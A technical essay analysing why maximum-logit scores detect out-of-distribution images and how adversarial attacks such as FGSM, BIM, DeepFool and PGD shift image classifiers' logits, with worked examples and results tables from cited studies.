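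Researchers trained a 40-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on six unfamiliar datasets. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 81.0%. The highest cosine alone did slightly better, at 81.8%, while the feature norm alone reached 56.9%, little better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the maximum logit is effective because of the cosine, and that the norm makes it less effective.

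This is evidence against a uniform weakening of all features, which would shorten the feature vector without changing any cosine. But it doesn't count against the familiarity hypothesis, because if the features of one class are missing and others remain, the proportions change and the cosine falls. In the classifier for dogs, birds and cars, the dog photograph had activations of 4, 0.5 and 0 for fur, beak and wheel, and the teapot had 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The table splits their maximum logits into the three factors for both sets of weights.

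| Weights (own feature, others) | Image | Feature norm | Weight length | Cosine | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 | Dog | 4.03 | 2.45 | 0.76 | 7.5 |
| 2, −1 | Dog, all activations halved | 2.02 | 2.45 | 0.76 | 3.75 |
| 2, −1 | Teapot | 1.22 | 2.45 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4, 1 | Dog | 4.03 | 4.24 | 0.96 | 16.5 |
| 4, 1 | Teapot | 1.22 | 4.24 | 0.96 | 5 |

With the first set of weights, both the norm and the cosine are lower for the teapot. With the second, the cosines are almost equal, so nearly all of the drop comes from the norm. Yet the two sets of weights give every image the same probabilities. The share of a drop attributed to direction therefore depends on the average class weight vector. Zhang and Xiang used SGD with weight decay, which should have brought that average close to zero. Their result may not hold for the 2019 digit classifier, whose average was not zero.

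The result also depends on the training method. Zhang and Xiang repeated the test with focal loss, which gives more weight to images the network classifies poorly, and with center loss, which pulls the feature vectors of each class toward their average. They also trained networks with a cosine classifier, which during training uses only the cosines multiplied by a constant. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

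| Last layer during training | Loss | Maximum logit | Highest cosine | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 81.0 | 81.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary | Focal | 80.2 | 81.5 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary | Center | 79.0 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 82.5 | 84.1 | 76.4 |
| Cosine | Focal | 83.4 | 90.9 | 69.9 |
| Cosine | Center | 89.6 | 77.4 | 89.9 |

In the ordinary network with focal loss, the norm was slightly worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images, so these images tended to have longer feature vectors than familiar ones. With a cosine classifier and center loss, the norm was far better than the cosine, so the norm is not a weak detector in all image classifiers.

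Zhang and Xiang argue that, with an ordinary last layer, training can reduce the loss by lengthening the feature vectors of easy images, while those of difficult images stay short. The feature norms of known images therefore vary widely and overlap with those of unfamiliar images. A cosine classifier prevents this because its loss doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector.

Other researchers also disagree about whether unfamiliar images have short feature vectors. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that these vectors can be long, which raises the detection score. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) cite some studies that found longer vectors for unfamiliar images and others, including Vaze and colleagues' work, that found shorter ones. In one of Vaze and colleagues' plots, the unknown images have longer vectors than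 some known classes and shorter vectors than others.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested PostMax, a detector that divides the maximum logit by the feature norm, which leaves roughly the cosine. On NINCO, the hand-checked set of images outside ImageNet's classes, PostMax had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit in four large, recent networks. The biggest gain was from 78.6% to 87.2%, in a transformer called Hiera-H. In a ResNet-50, the AUROC fell slightly, from 72.9% to 72.2%. The feature vector's direction thus seems to carry most of the useful information in the newer networks, but dividing by the norm doesn't always help.

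### Networks that normalize their features

CLIP rescales each image vector to length 1, so halving every entry of the vector first would not change its logits. Hein and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply to CLIP, because the rescaling prevents any image from pushing the logits beyond about 100, however large its pixel values.

Weak activation can still lower CLIP's maximum logit if it affects some features more than others. Suppose a text vector is (0.8, 0.6) and an image vector before rescaling is (8, 6). Their cosine is 1, the highest possible. If the first feature drops to 2, the image vector becomes (2, 6), or (0.32, 0.95) after rescaling, and the cosine falls to 0.82 because the second feature is now too strong relative to the first. CLIP's logit for a class therefore falls when the features that match the class are weak compared with the image's other features.

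The length that such a network discards can still help detect out-of-distribution images. In Zhang and Xiang's cosine classifier trained with cross-entropy, the norm before rescaling had an AUROC of 76.4%, even though it had no influence on the loss. *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-Based SoftMax Loss* (Noh et al., 2023) combines this norm with the Mahalanobis distance in networks trained on cosines, and reports detection results at least comparable to those of the best existing methods.

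Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) normalized the feature vectors of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 during training and also obtained competitive detection results. They attribute this to neural collapse, the tendency of cross-entropy to pull each class's feature vectors toward a single point late in training. Normalization removes this pull on the vectors' lengths, so the lengths can retain more information about the image. An image can therefore activate a network weakly without the weak activation affecting the logits.

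### Removing length from the training loss

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others widens, so training tends to make the logits larger even after the classifier has the label right. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, found that as they trained a network on CIFAR-10, its logit vectors also grew longer for unfamiliar images, in this case house numbers from SVHN.

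Their method, LogitNorm, removes the incentive. During training, it replaces each logit with

logit k / (τ × length of the logit vector)

before applying softmax. With τ set to 0.04, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the resulting vector has length 25 for every image. Training can then reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector. At test time, the network uses its original logits. Wei and colleagues compared LogitNorm with ordinary cross-entropy and with a version of cross-entropy that adds a penalty for long logit vectors. The AUROC values are for the softmax baseline, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

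| Training loss | Length, CIFAR-10 | Length, SVHN | Difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | −15% | 91.6% |
| Cross-entropy with penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | −8% | 73.3% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | −67% | 96.9% |

Removing cross-entropy's reward for large logits made the relative difference in length between the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images much larger. If that reward were the only reason familiar images have strong activations, the difference should have shrunk. Something else must make the logits of familiar images longer. One possible cause is that the training images strengthen shared patterns even when their length doesn't affect the loss, as may happen in contrastive learning.

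Wei and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that growing logits cause overconfidence on unfamiliar images. But the penalty made the logits for familiar images almost as short as LogitNorm did, and detection got much worse, so short logits alone aren't enough to improve detection. LogitNorm also changes what the earlier layers learn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of different features. And because the length combines all ten logits, it doesn't show whether the minimum logit rose or fell.

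The improvement isn't universal either. In Zhang and Xiang's comparison, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 77.8% with LogitNorm, lower than the 81.6% of the softmax baseline with ordinary training. With a DenseNet, LogitNorm's AUROC was 81.8%, higher than the softmax baseline's 78.8% but slightly lower than the maximum logit's.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) modifies LogitNorm. Its code uses the lengths of the differences between class weight vectors. Dividing the difference between two classes' logits by the corresponding length gives the feature vector's distance from the boundary between those classes, ignoring biases. The modified training improved six detectors, including the softmax baseline and ReAct, on unfamiliar images both similar to and very different from the training data. Plots of the maximum logit also show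 a clearer separation between regions of high and low confidence. Because the method, like LogitNorm, changes the whole network, these results show that training can widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, but not what causes that gap in an ordinary classifier.

### Evidence that small weights discard

An unfamiliar image can have all the features of a known class along with others that don't belong to it. Suppose the classifier for dogs, birds and cars has a fourth feature, for stripes, with a weight of 0 for "dog". A striped, furry animal with activations of 4 for fur, 0.5 for beak, 0 for wheel and 6 for stripes gets the same "dog" logit as the ordinary dog photograph, 7.5. The stripes are strong evidence that the animal isn't a typical dog, but the weight of 0 removes them from the sum. If no other class gets a higher logit, the maximum logit stays at 7.5.

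Rabinowitz and colleagues call this general idea the attenuation hypothesis. To tell known classes apart, the last layer needs, for each class, small weights on features that matter only to other classes. Those small weights also remove evidence that could show an image is unfamiliar. The hypothesis complements the familiarity hypothesis by explaining why the logits respond mainly to missing features. It can't explain low logits, since it describes unfamiliar images whose logits stay high.

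We can recover some of the lost evidence from the cosine. The stripes lengthen the feature vector from 4.03 to 7.23 without changing the "dog" logit, so the cosine falls from 0.76 to 0.42. This may be one reason dividing by the norm helps in many networks.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with one ImageNet class in Hiera-H. The class's logit averaged 8.96 for 40 images of the class and 8.14 for the NINCO images that the network most confidently assigned to it, although the NINCO images' feature vectors looked quite different from those of the class images. These NINCO images are extreme cases because they are the network's most confident errors for the class.

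The COSTARR detector describes an image with two vectors. The first is the feature vector before weighting. The second contains each activation multiplied by its weight, the products that the last layer adds to get the logit. COSTARR joins the two vectors, computes the cosine between the result and the average for the predicted class, and multiplies that cosine by a rescaled maximum logit.

They removed each part in turn to find out which ones matter. The table gives NINCO scores from 0 to 1. Each score is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts. ConvNeXtV2-H is a large convolutional network.

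| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Products only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Products and features | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues take this as strong evidence for their hypothesis, because the full method did best and the versions with only products or only features were significantly worse overall. The sizes of the differences suggest a more limited conclusion, since in Hiera-H the products alone account for almost all of the improvement over the maximum logit, from 0.706 to 0.807, even though the small weights have already reduced the unusual features in them.

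Much of the useful information in Hiera-H therefore seems to remain after the last layer multiplies the features by its weights, and to be lost when the layer adds up the products. For example, contributions of 6, 0 and 0 give the same logit as contributions of 2, 2 and 2. COSTARR can compare the pattern of contributions with the usual one for the class, while the maximum logit contains only the total.

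ResNet-50 fits the attenuation hypothesis better, since the unweighted features scored much higher than the products. But the versions without the logit also used the highest similarity to assign the class label, so some of the low score for the products could come from known images that got the wrong label rather than from unknown images that the system accepted.

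## How an attack moves the logits

Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that attacked images have low logits because competing classes are easier to push down than the target class is to push up. How far an attack moves a logit depends on how hard the attack's loss pushes on it and how strongly it responds when pixels change. The usual loss pushes equally hard in both directions, so if competing classes are easier to push down, it must be because their logits respond more strongly to pixel changes. The maximum logit can also be low simply because the attack stops once the label has changed.

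### What the loss pushes on

A targeted attack usually changes the image so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss for the target class. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derive the direction in which this loss pushes each logit:

push on logit k = y_k − p_k

As in training, p_k is the probability of class k, but y_k is now 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. The target gets an upward push of 1 − p_target, and each competing class gets a downward push equal to its own probability. Together, the downward pushes again equal the upward one in size.

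An untargeted attack increases the loss for the true class, which reverses the pushes of a training step. The true class's logit gets a downward push of 1 − p_true, and every other logit gets an upward push equal to its class's probability.

The table shows both kinds of push for an image whose true class starts with a logit of 9. A rival class, which is the target of the targeted attack, starts at 4, and a third class starts at −1. The other two rows show points that an attack might reach later.

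| Logits (true, rival, third) | Targeted: true | Targeted: rival | Targeted: third | Untargeted: true | Untargeted: rival | Untargeted: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, −1 | −0.99326 | +0.99331 | −0.00005 | −0.00674 | +0.00669 | +0.00005 |
| 6.5, 6.5, −1 | −0.49986 | +0.50014 | −0.00028 | −0.50014 | +0.49986 | +0.00028 |
| 2, 12, 0 | −0.00005 | +0.00005 | −0.00001 | −0.99995 | +0.99995 | +0.00001 |

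The targeted loss doesn't favor lowering the other logits over raising the target logit. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so raising the target logit by 1 reduces the loss exactly as much as lowering every other logit by 1.

The loss also can't explain why the lowest logit falls. The class with the lowest logit has the lowest probability, so the loss pushes its logit less than that of any other competing class, and in an untargeted attack it pushes that logit up.

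The two kinds of attack differ most after the label has changed. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes a targeted attack as moving the feature vector toward the target's class weight vector and away from those of the other classes. It finds that the other classes' probabilities soon approach zero, so the push on the feature vector weakens and the target's lead stops growing. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly finds that the gradient after success depends on the gap between the two highest logits, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1.

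The untargeted push, by contrast, starts weak on a confidently classified image and approaches its full strength after the label has changed. A weak push doesn't slow down FGSM or BIM in their usual form, because they use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. But *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the gradient is zero when the computed softmax probability equals 1. The attack then leaves the image unchanged, so any test set that contains only misclassified images excludes it.

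### Which kind of attack the 2019 study ran

Aigrain and Detyniecki probably ran their 2019 attacks without a target class. They used the CleverHans library, and according to the documentation for its *attacks module*, FGSM and BIM are targeted only if the user supplies a target class. If the user supplies no label, both attacks take the classifier's prediction as the label and move the image away from it.

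Without a target, FGSM and BIM push down only the logit of the class that the classifier originally predicted and push up all the others. DeepFool doesn't use cross-entropy. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepFool estimates the image's distance from the boundary with each other class and moves it toward the nearest boundary. Each step therefore depends on the gap between just two logits.

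An untargeted attack can still concentrate on one wrong class. In the example, the attack initially pushes the rival's logit up about 148 times as strongly as the third class's, because the rival's logit is 5 higher and e⁵ is about 148. The rival's share of the push grows as its logit rises. The attack then acts much like a targeted attack toward the rival, except that the push doesn't fade after the label changes.

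### How the logits respond to the pixels

An attack can only change pixels, and each pixel can affect every logit. For a small change to the image,

change in logit k ≈ sum over all pixels of (sensitivity of logit k to the pixel × change in the pixel)

A logit's sensitivity to a pixel is its derivative with respect to that pixel. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with one row per class and one column per pixel. In a ReLU network, the formula is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off.

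Goodfellow and colleagues point out that small pixel changes can add up to a large change in a logit. If an MNIST logit's sensitivity to each pixel averages 0.05 in absolute value, then changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 in the right direction moves the logit by about 3.9. But they note that a single change usually can't align with the weights of all the classes. The changes that lower one logit will also move the others, whether or not the loss depends on them.

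To find the direction for each pixel, FGSM multiplies every class's row by the push on that class, adds up the rows and takes the sign of the result. Take an image with only two pixels and the same starting logits of 9, 4 and −1. The Jacobian has these rows:

- True class: (30, 0)
- Rival: (0, 10)
- Third class: (10, −10)

Both the targeted and the untargeted attack make the first pixel darker and the second brighter. With a step of 0.125, the true class's logit falls by 30 × 0.125 = 3.75 and the rival's rises by 10 × 0.125 = 1.25, so both equal 5.25. The third class's logit falls by 2.5, to −3.5, even though the loss hardly depends on it.

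The maximum, minimum and mean logits all fall, as they did in the 2019 study. The true class's logit falls three times as far as the rival's rises because it is three times as sensitive to the pixel that affects it. In this case, suppressing the true class's logit could be easier than raising the rival's.

The true class's logit may be more sensitive to pixel changes than a rival's. Each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, and the weights are its sensitivities. If the constants are similar, a true class with a logit of 9 must get more from the pixels than a rival with a logit of 4, so an attack might be able to lower the true class's logit more than it can raise the rival's. This isn't guaranteed, because the rival can be just as sensitive to pixels that are currently dark.

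However, the difference also depends on the average class weight vector. Subtracting the average class weight vector and the average bias from the last layer turns the starting logits into 5, 0 and −5. It also subtracts the average row, (13.33, 0), from each row of the Jacobian. The table shows the same attack on both versions of the network.

| Last layer | Logits before | Logits after | Change: true | Change: rival | Change: third |
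|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 4, −1 | 5.25, 5.25, −3.5 | −3.75 | +1.25 | −2.5 |
| Average removed | 5, 0, −5 | 2.92, 2.92, −5.83 | −2.08 | +2.92 | −0.83 |

The two versions give every image the same probabilities, so the attack makes the same pixel changes in both. But lowering the true class's logit looks easier in the first version, while raising the rival's looks easier in the second. Whether suppression is easier therefore depends partly on the average class weight vector. An attack can lower the logits overall only if that average is nonzero, as it was in the 2019 digit classifier.

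Measurements by Roth and colleagues suggest that attacks have limited control over individual logits. In a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the pixel changes made by an iterative attack were strongly aligned with the patterns of pixel changes that affect the feature vector most. Each pattern changes the features in fixed proportions, and the last layer turns those changes into changes in all ten logits. Some of the change can therefore be a shift common to all the logits, which does not help the attack.

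They also found that the linear formula became less accurate farther from the original image, especially in a normally trained network. The two-pixel calculation is therefore a guide only for small steps. An iterative attack such as BIM recalculates the sensitivities at every step.

### Fewer pixels to lower the true class

Wiyatno and colleagues ran what looks like a direct test of whether lowering is easier than raising. Their attack changes two pixels at a time, choosing the pair that most affects the softmax probabilities. One version raises the probability of a target class, and another lowers the probability of the true class. For the targeted version, they counted only the target class that the attack reached fastest. The table gives the average number of pixels changed by the versions that make pixels brighter.

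| Dataset | Raising a target | Lowering the true class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.7 | 17.5 |

Lowering the true class's probability took far fewer pixels on all three datasets. But we can't infer much about the logits from this result, because the probabilities add up to 1. If the true class loses 10 percentage points, the other classes gain 10 in total, whichever logits changed. The version without a target also has more freedom, since it can start by bringing one wrong class closer to the true class and end with the image classified as another. The comparison doesn't include existing versions of the attack that use logits instead of probabilities.

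### Where the attack stops

The maximum logit can fall even if the true class's logit falls by as much as the rival's rises. Suppose the logits again start at 9 for the true class, 4 for the rival and −1 for a third class, and the first two change at the same rate. They meet at 6.5, while the third stays at −1. An attack that stops there lowers the maximum from 9 to 6.5. If the attack continues, the logits might end at 2, 12 and 0, with a higher maximum than the original image had.

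DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the rival and true class end up with nearly equal logits. It typically enlarges the total change by only 2% to make sure the image is past the boundary. In the example, this would put the rival's logit at 6.55 and the true class's at 6.45, for a confidence of about 52%. This is close to the 54% average that Aigrain and Detyniecki report for DeepFool images.

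FGSM doesn't check where its single step takes the image. If the step is too short, the label stays the same, and the 2019 study would have discarded the image. A longer step can take the image well past the decision boundary. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, the network misclassified 87.15% of the images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. For a probability that high, the top logit must be at least 3.3 above the next one.

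BIM has more opportunity to continue after the prediction changes, because the CleverHans code fixes the label to the classifier's first prediction and runs every step even if the prediction changes. By default, it takes ten steps of 0.05 and limits the total change in each pixel to 0.3, so a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after six steps. Until the pixels reach their limits, BIM can keep lowering the original class's logit and raising the logit of the class that has overtaken it.

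The 2019 maximum logits follow the order this account predicts, with 3.4 for DeepFool, 8.8 for FGSM and 10.8 for BIM, compared with 16.5 for correctly classified digits. Suppression alone does not obviously explain this order. The confidence scores on the CIFAR-10 classifier also fit this account, since the softmax baseline's AUROC of 14.4 means BIM images usually had higher confidence than normal ones.

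The order is only moderately strong evidence, because the attacks also differ in other ways and their strengths in the 2019 study are unknown. Discarding the images that kept their label may also have left FGSM and BIM with digits that were easy to attack, perhaps because those digits had lower maximum logits before the attack.

Early stopping probably doesn't explain the whole drop either. If the true class's logit had fallen from 16.5 to 3.4 and its rival's had risen by the same amount to meet it, the rival's would have started at −9.7. That is a lead of about 26, while a lead of 6.8 over nine equal competitors is enough for 99% confidence. The 2019 paper doesn't report the second-highest logit, so such large leads are possible, but they seem unlikely as an average. Equal and opposite changes would also have left the mean logit unchanged, but all three attacked sets had lower mean logits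 than the correct digits. An unequal response or a common shift probably lowered the logits as well.

### Telling the explanations apart

An attack usually moves the maximum logit from the true class to another class, so comparing the maximum before and after the attack compares two different classes. A better measurement is the change in the newly predicted class's logit from the original image to the attacked one. In an untargeted attack, this class can be identified only after the attack has finished.

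The table shows how the logits 9, 4 and −1 could change under each explanation. Shifting every logit by the same amount can't change the label by itself, so the last row combines this common shift with early stopping.

| Explanation | Final logits (true, winner, third) | Change in maximum | Change in minimum | Change in winner's logit | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 3, 4, −4 | −5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
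| Early stopping | 6.5, 6.5, −1 | −2.5 | 0 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Continued optimization | 2, 12, 0 | +3 | +1 | +8 | +0.67 |
| Early stopping and a common shift of −4 | 2.5, 2.5, −5 | −6.5 | −4 | −1.5 | −4 |

The maximum logit falls in three of the four rows, but the maximum and minimum both fall only under suppression and the common shift. In the example, these two differ in the logit of the class that wins after the attack, which suppression leaves unchanged and the common shift lowers. The 2019 study reports that logit's value after the attack, since it is the maximum, but not its value before.

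However, we can't always distinguish suppression from a common shift. If every competitor falls by 5 and the winner stays at 4, we can equally say that all the logits fell by 5 and the winner then rose by 5. Both descriptions give the same logits, so we can't choose between them by measuring the logits. A fall in the winner's own logit is clearer evidence of a common shift, because suppressing competitors can't by itself lower it.

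Varying the stopping point would test the early-stopping explanation directly. An attack by Carlini and Wagner allows this through a setting called κ, the lead that the target logit must reach over the next-highest logit. Wiyatno and colleagues explain that the logit part of the attack's loss stops improving once the target has this lead. Until then, it pushes up the target logit and pushes down only the highest of the others, so any change in the remaining logits is a side effect of the changes to the pixels.

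For the same starting logits, the explanations predict different maximum logits as κ increases:

| Required lead κ | Equal movement | Suppression only | Equal movement and a common shift of −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 4 | 7.5 |

With equal movement, the maximum returns to its original value of 9 when κ reaches 5, the true class's original lead, and rises above 9 for larger κ. With suppression only, it stays at 4 however large κ becomes. The last column assumes the common shift stays the same size. A larger κ usually requires larger pixel changes, which could make the shift grow too, so the experiment would also need to record the mean logit at each κ.

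## What measurements on attacked images show

Aigrain and Detyniecki compared groups of images. Later measurements of the same images before and after an attack show that the true class's logit almost always falls. The maximum logit can end up lower or much higher, depending largely on how far the attack continues after the predicted label changes.

Most of these experiments used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated signed steps as BIM does but starts from a random point within the allowed pixel changes. PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

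### Which logits change

Xuan, Zhu and Li (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD-20 and compared each class's logit before and after. In 99.69% of the successful attacks, the true class's logit fell more than any other. The logit of the wrongly predicted class rose markedly, and the other eight changed little. An appendix instead describes the 99.69% as the share of true-class logits that fell significantly.

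The change in a class's logit is the dot product of the class's weight vector and the change in the feature vector. Xuan and colleagues use this to distinguish three patterns that a successful attack can produce. The table illustrates them with a true class whose logit starts at 9 and a class whose logit starts at 4 but is highest after the attack.

| Pattern | True class | Winner | Change in maximum |
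|---|---|---|---|
| True class falls, winner rises | 9 → 5 | 4 → 8 | −1 |
| True class falls far, winner falls slightly or stays level | 9 → 2 | 4 → 3 | −6 |
| Winner rises far, true class rises slightly or stays level | 9 → 10 | 4 → 12 | +3 |

They consider it rare for the true class's logit to rise. Their measurements mostly show the true class's logit falling and the winning class's logit rising.

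This supports only part of Aigrain and Detyniecki's explanation, that an attack lowers the competing classes because this is easier than raising the target. The true class does fall, but the other eight competitors hardly move. The winning class also rises, which lowering the competitors would not produce by itself. Xuan and colleagues don't compare the size of the rise with the size of the fall, so we can't tell from their results which is easier.

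A large common shift would have moved all ten logits, so the small changes in the other eight are also evidence against one in this network. They make a lower minimum logit harder to explain too. The true class's logit may fall so far that it becomes the new minimum. If an untargeted attack changed logits of 9, 4 and −1 to −3, 10 and −1, the minimum would fall by 2 with no change in the third logit. PGD and BIM could do this because they keep lowering the true class's logit after the predicted label changes. DeepFool stops while the true class is still near the top, so a lower minimum on its images would need another explanation.

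Xuan and colleagues also used the pattern to recover the true label. They first run the image through a second network to remove the attack, a step called purification. They then pick the class whose logit rises most during purification, because the logit that the attack lowered most should recover the most. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that received the correct label. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks, two of them variants of PGD.

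| Attack | No defense | Highest logit after purification | Largest rise during purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 0 | 18 | 70 |
| Carlini and Wagner, small change per pixel | 3 | 65 | 88 |
| Carlini and Wagner, small total change | 41 | 57 | 80 |
| AutoAttack | 0 | 55 | 78 |

Purification gave the true class the highest logit in only 18% of PGD-20 images, but the true class's logit rose the most in 70%. The method also worked for attacks other than PGD, which suggests that a large fall in the true class's logit is common among them. Xuan and colleagues note that attacks can be designed to avoid this pattern, but in their experiments such attacks were usually slower and less successful.

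On ImageNet, PGD raised the mean of the 1,000 logits in most cases, the opposite of what Aigrain and Detyniecki found for digits. Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* by attacking all 50,000 validation images with ten steps that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

The text doesn't give the size of the rise in the mean logit, which could be very small. If the winner rose by 30, the true class fell by 10 and the other 998 logits stayed the same, the mean would rise by only 0.02. Li and colleagues used pretrained networks from PyTorch's library, which were probably trained with SGD and weight decay. The average class weight vector would then be close to zero, so the mean logit could change only slightly. The rise is still evidence against a general downward shift.

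Li and colleagues then trained a small network to recover the original label from an attacked image's logits alone. PGD had reduced their classifiers' accuracy to nearly 0%. With this network's corrections, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 3.74% lower than without the attack, and a VGG-16's was 6.01% lower. The network relied on changes that attacks made to the logits of the same few classes, whichever class the classifier predicted. So the logits of uninvolved classes may change little, but they change consistently. This fits the view that they change as a side effect of changing pixels to alter the leading classes' logits.

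### Attacks that continue after they succeed

An attack can keep changing an image after the classifier is 100% confident in the wrong class. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, call the result an over-optimized adversarial example. They ran targeted versions of BIM and the Carlini and Wagner attack for 100 steps on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, producing 1,000 adversarial images. Confidence reached 100% after a few steps, but the highest logit kept rising. It rose more with the Carlini and Wagner attack, for which they set κ, the required lead of the target class's logit over the next highest, to 40.

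Softmax confidence barely reflects this growth because it is already close to 100%. With two classes, a logit lead of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%, and a lead of 20 gives 99.9999998%. Suppression alone can't explain the rising maximum logit.

To test whether such logits are abnormal, Ozbulak and colleagues set a threshold for each class from the maximum logits of correctly classified training images. They took the value that 75% of these logits fall below, then added k times the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. If the middle half runs from 10 to 14, for example, k = 3.9 gives a threshold of 14 + 3.9 × 4 = 29.6. They chose the smallest k for which no genuine training or test image exceeded the threshold for its class.

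They then generated 500 adversarial images, each meant to reach the highest possible logit, for each of the ten classes in MNIST, the ten in CIFAR-10 and ten of those in ImageNet. The table shows the share of the range from zero to the highest attacked logit that lay above the threshold, averaged over classes. The last column gives the corresponding ratio for a class with exactly this average share.

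| Dataset and network | k | Share of range above threshold | Highest attacked logit ÷ threshold (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.2 | 26% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 4.9 | 68% | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 4.6 | 75% | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.9 | 79% | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 4.9 | 89% | 9.1 |

On every dataset, attacks reached logits that no genuine image had. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the shares as the approximate proportion of adversarial images that their thresholds detect, but the formula measures a range of logits, not a number of images. It also depends on the most extreme image in each class. An attack that stops soon after the label changes would usually stay below the threshold. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the thresholds could keep the logits under them.

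The highest attacked logits were about 7 times as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, and about 200 times as large on ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute this to image resolution. With more pixels, an attack can combine more small changes, and an ImageNet image for ResNet-50 has 192 times as many pixel values as an MNIST digit. But the networks also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to resolution. MNIST had the smallest overshoot, which may be one reason BIM didn't produce unusually high maximum logits in the 2019 digit classifier.

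The attack's loss also affects how far the logits rise. *Logit Margin Matters* tracks the target class's logit and the two highest other logits during targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, averaged over 50 images. With cross-entropy loss, all three rose quickly in the first few steps. The target's lead then leveled off, and all three logits fell together.

The joint fall resembles a shift common to all 1,000 logits, which cross-entropy doesn't prevent. But three logits aren't enough to show whether all of them fell. If the mean logit was close to zero, as is likely for a standard ResNet-50, some of the other 997 must have risen.

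With a loss that rewards only a higher target logit, the target's logit and its lead kept growing, but the two highest other logits also rose considerably. Moving the feature vector toward the target's class weight vector raises the logits of every class whose weight vector points in a similar direction.

To test whether the lead levels off because the push weakens, the same paper divides all the logits by a constant T before softmax. With one rival and a lead of 10, the push on each logit is normally only 0.00005. Dividing the logits by 5 raises the rival's probability to 12%, and dividing them by 20 raises it to 38%, so the push is much stronger. With both values of T, the target's logit and lead kept growing, as they did with the loss based only on the target's logit. This is good evidence that the weakening push limits the lead under ordinary cross-entropy.

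In Ozbulak and colleagues' BIM attack, the highest logit kept rising for 100 steps, which seems to conflict with the later fall under cross-entropy on the same kind of network. Differences in step size and perturbation limits could explain this. Attacks designed to fool several networks also commonly average gradients over successive steps and randomly resize the image, which changes the path they take.

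### The maximum logit as a detector of attacks

If attacks generally lowered the maximum logit, an out-of-distribution detector based on it should also catch attacked images. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors on attacked images. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit with a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. Patch PGD could change only the pixels in a randomly placed square, but with no limit on the size of the change.

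| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 84.9 | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| FGSM | 81.0 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Patch PGD | 73.8 | 66.4 | 10.7 |
| PGD | 39.7 | 24.4 | 0.12 |

An AUROC below 50% means that attacked images tended to have higher maximum logits than clean ones. DeepFool and FGSM lowered the maximum logit on all three datasets, as they had in the 2019 experiment, but PGD raised it on all three. When clean ImageNet images were paired with PGD images, the clean image had the higher maximum logit in only about one pair in 800.

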